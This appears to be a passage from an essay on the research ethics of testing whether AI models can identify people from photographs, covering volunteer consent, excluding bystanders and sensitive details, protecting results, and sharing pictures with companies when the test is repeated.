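Volunteers for this test should be adults who can refuse without consequences. Employees are convenient, and OpenAI used pictures of its own employees to represent private people, but staff may find it hard to refuse their employer. The consent form should state that the pictures will go to AI companies and that a search may uncover a volunteer's address or workplace. It should also state how long each company will keep the pictures and whether it may train on them. If a volunteer's picture and name get into training data, later models may recognise that person,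 which harms the volunteer and spoils the test.

A volunteer's consent doesn't cover everyone a picture might expose. Researchers should leave out tattoos that name a child or a former partner, and crop out passers-by. The public figures in the test haven't consented either, so researchers should use pictures of them at work. For a scene such as a politician leaving a cancer clinic, they can use an invented politician.

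The results also need protection, because a full record would show how to find each volunteer and link innocent people's names to pictures of someone else. Removing the volunteers' names may not be enough, because Lermen and colleagues also identified participants in Anthropic's interviews from the conversations alone. Researchers could publish the invented people's pictures, the questions and the overall scores, but keep the volunteers' pictures and the full answers private.

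Other groups will want to repeat the test. Running it in-house, as NIST did with Tatt-E, would avoid sharing the pictures, but only for models that researchers can run on their own computers. Most commercial assistants run on their companies' servers, so researchers would have to send the pictures to those companies, and a volunteer who later withdraws would depend on each company to delete them.
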